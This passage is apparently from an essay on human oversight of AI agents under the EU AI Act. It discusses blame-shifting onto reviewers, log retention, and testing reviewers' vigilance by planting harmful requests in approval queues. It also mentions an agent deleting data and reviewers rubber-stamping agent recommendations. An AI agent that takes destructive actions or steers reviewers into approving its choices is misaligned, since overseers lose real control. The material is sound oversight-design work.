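The reviewer may still take the blame in practice. The EDPS borrows Madeleine Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that the safety driver had been distracted and that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure its drivers were paying attention. The EDPS recommends investigating the whole system after such failures, including how many alerts the person had to handle.

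Records will affect who gets blamed. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If an agent deletes a table that a company reads once a year, the company may not notice the loss until the log is gone. Even if the log survives, it may show only that the reviewer clicked "approve", and not the misleading description on the screen.

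### Testing whether oversight works

Green's claim that people can't perform the required oversight can be tested. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily check Article 14's requirements, such as awareness of automation bias. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but it takes an experiment to find out whether reviewers would press it at the right time.

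The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, a routine part of X-ray screening that inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the operator whether they caught each one. A company could insert harmful requests into an approval queue in the same way, as long as the software never carries them out.

A useful test needs a fair number of planted requests. If a reviewer stops 24 of 30, the measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. At one request a week, the test would take about seven months. Pooling several reviewers' results would be faster but would hide the differences between them.

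Planting harmful requests as tests also makes them more common. If a reviewer sees about ten harmful requests a year, adding one planted request a week makes them about six times as common, which probably keeps the reviewer more alert. The measured catch rate therefore applies to reviewers who expect tests, and a company that stops testing can't assume the rate will stay the same.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. A poor result should therefore be blamed on the design as well as on the reviewer.

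A company can't use planted errors to test judgment calls, but it could repeat Herdağdelen and colleagues' coin-flip experiment with its own reviewers. If reviewers keep the ten-year-old invoices whenever the agent recommends keeping them and delete them whenever it recommends deletion, the agent is making the decision, even if a reviewer signs off on it.
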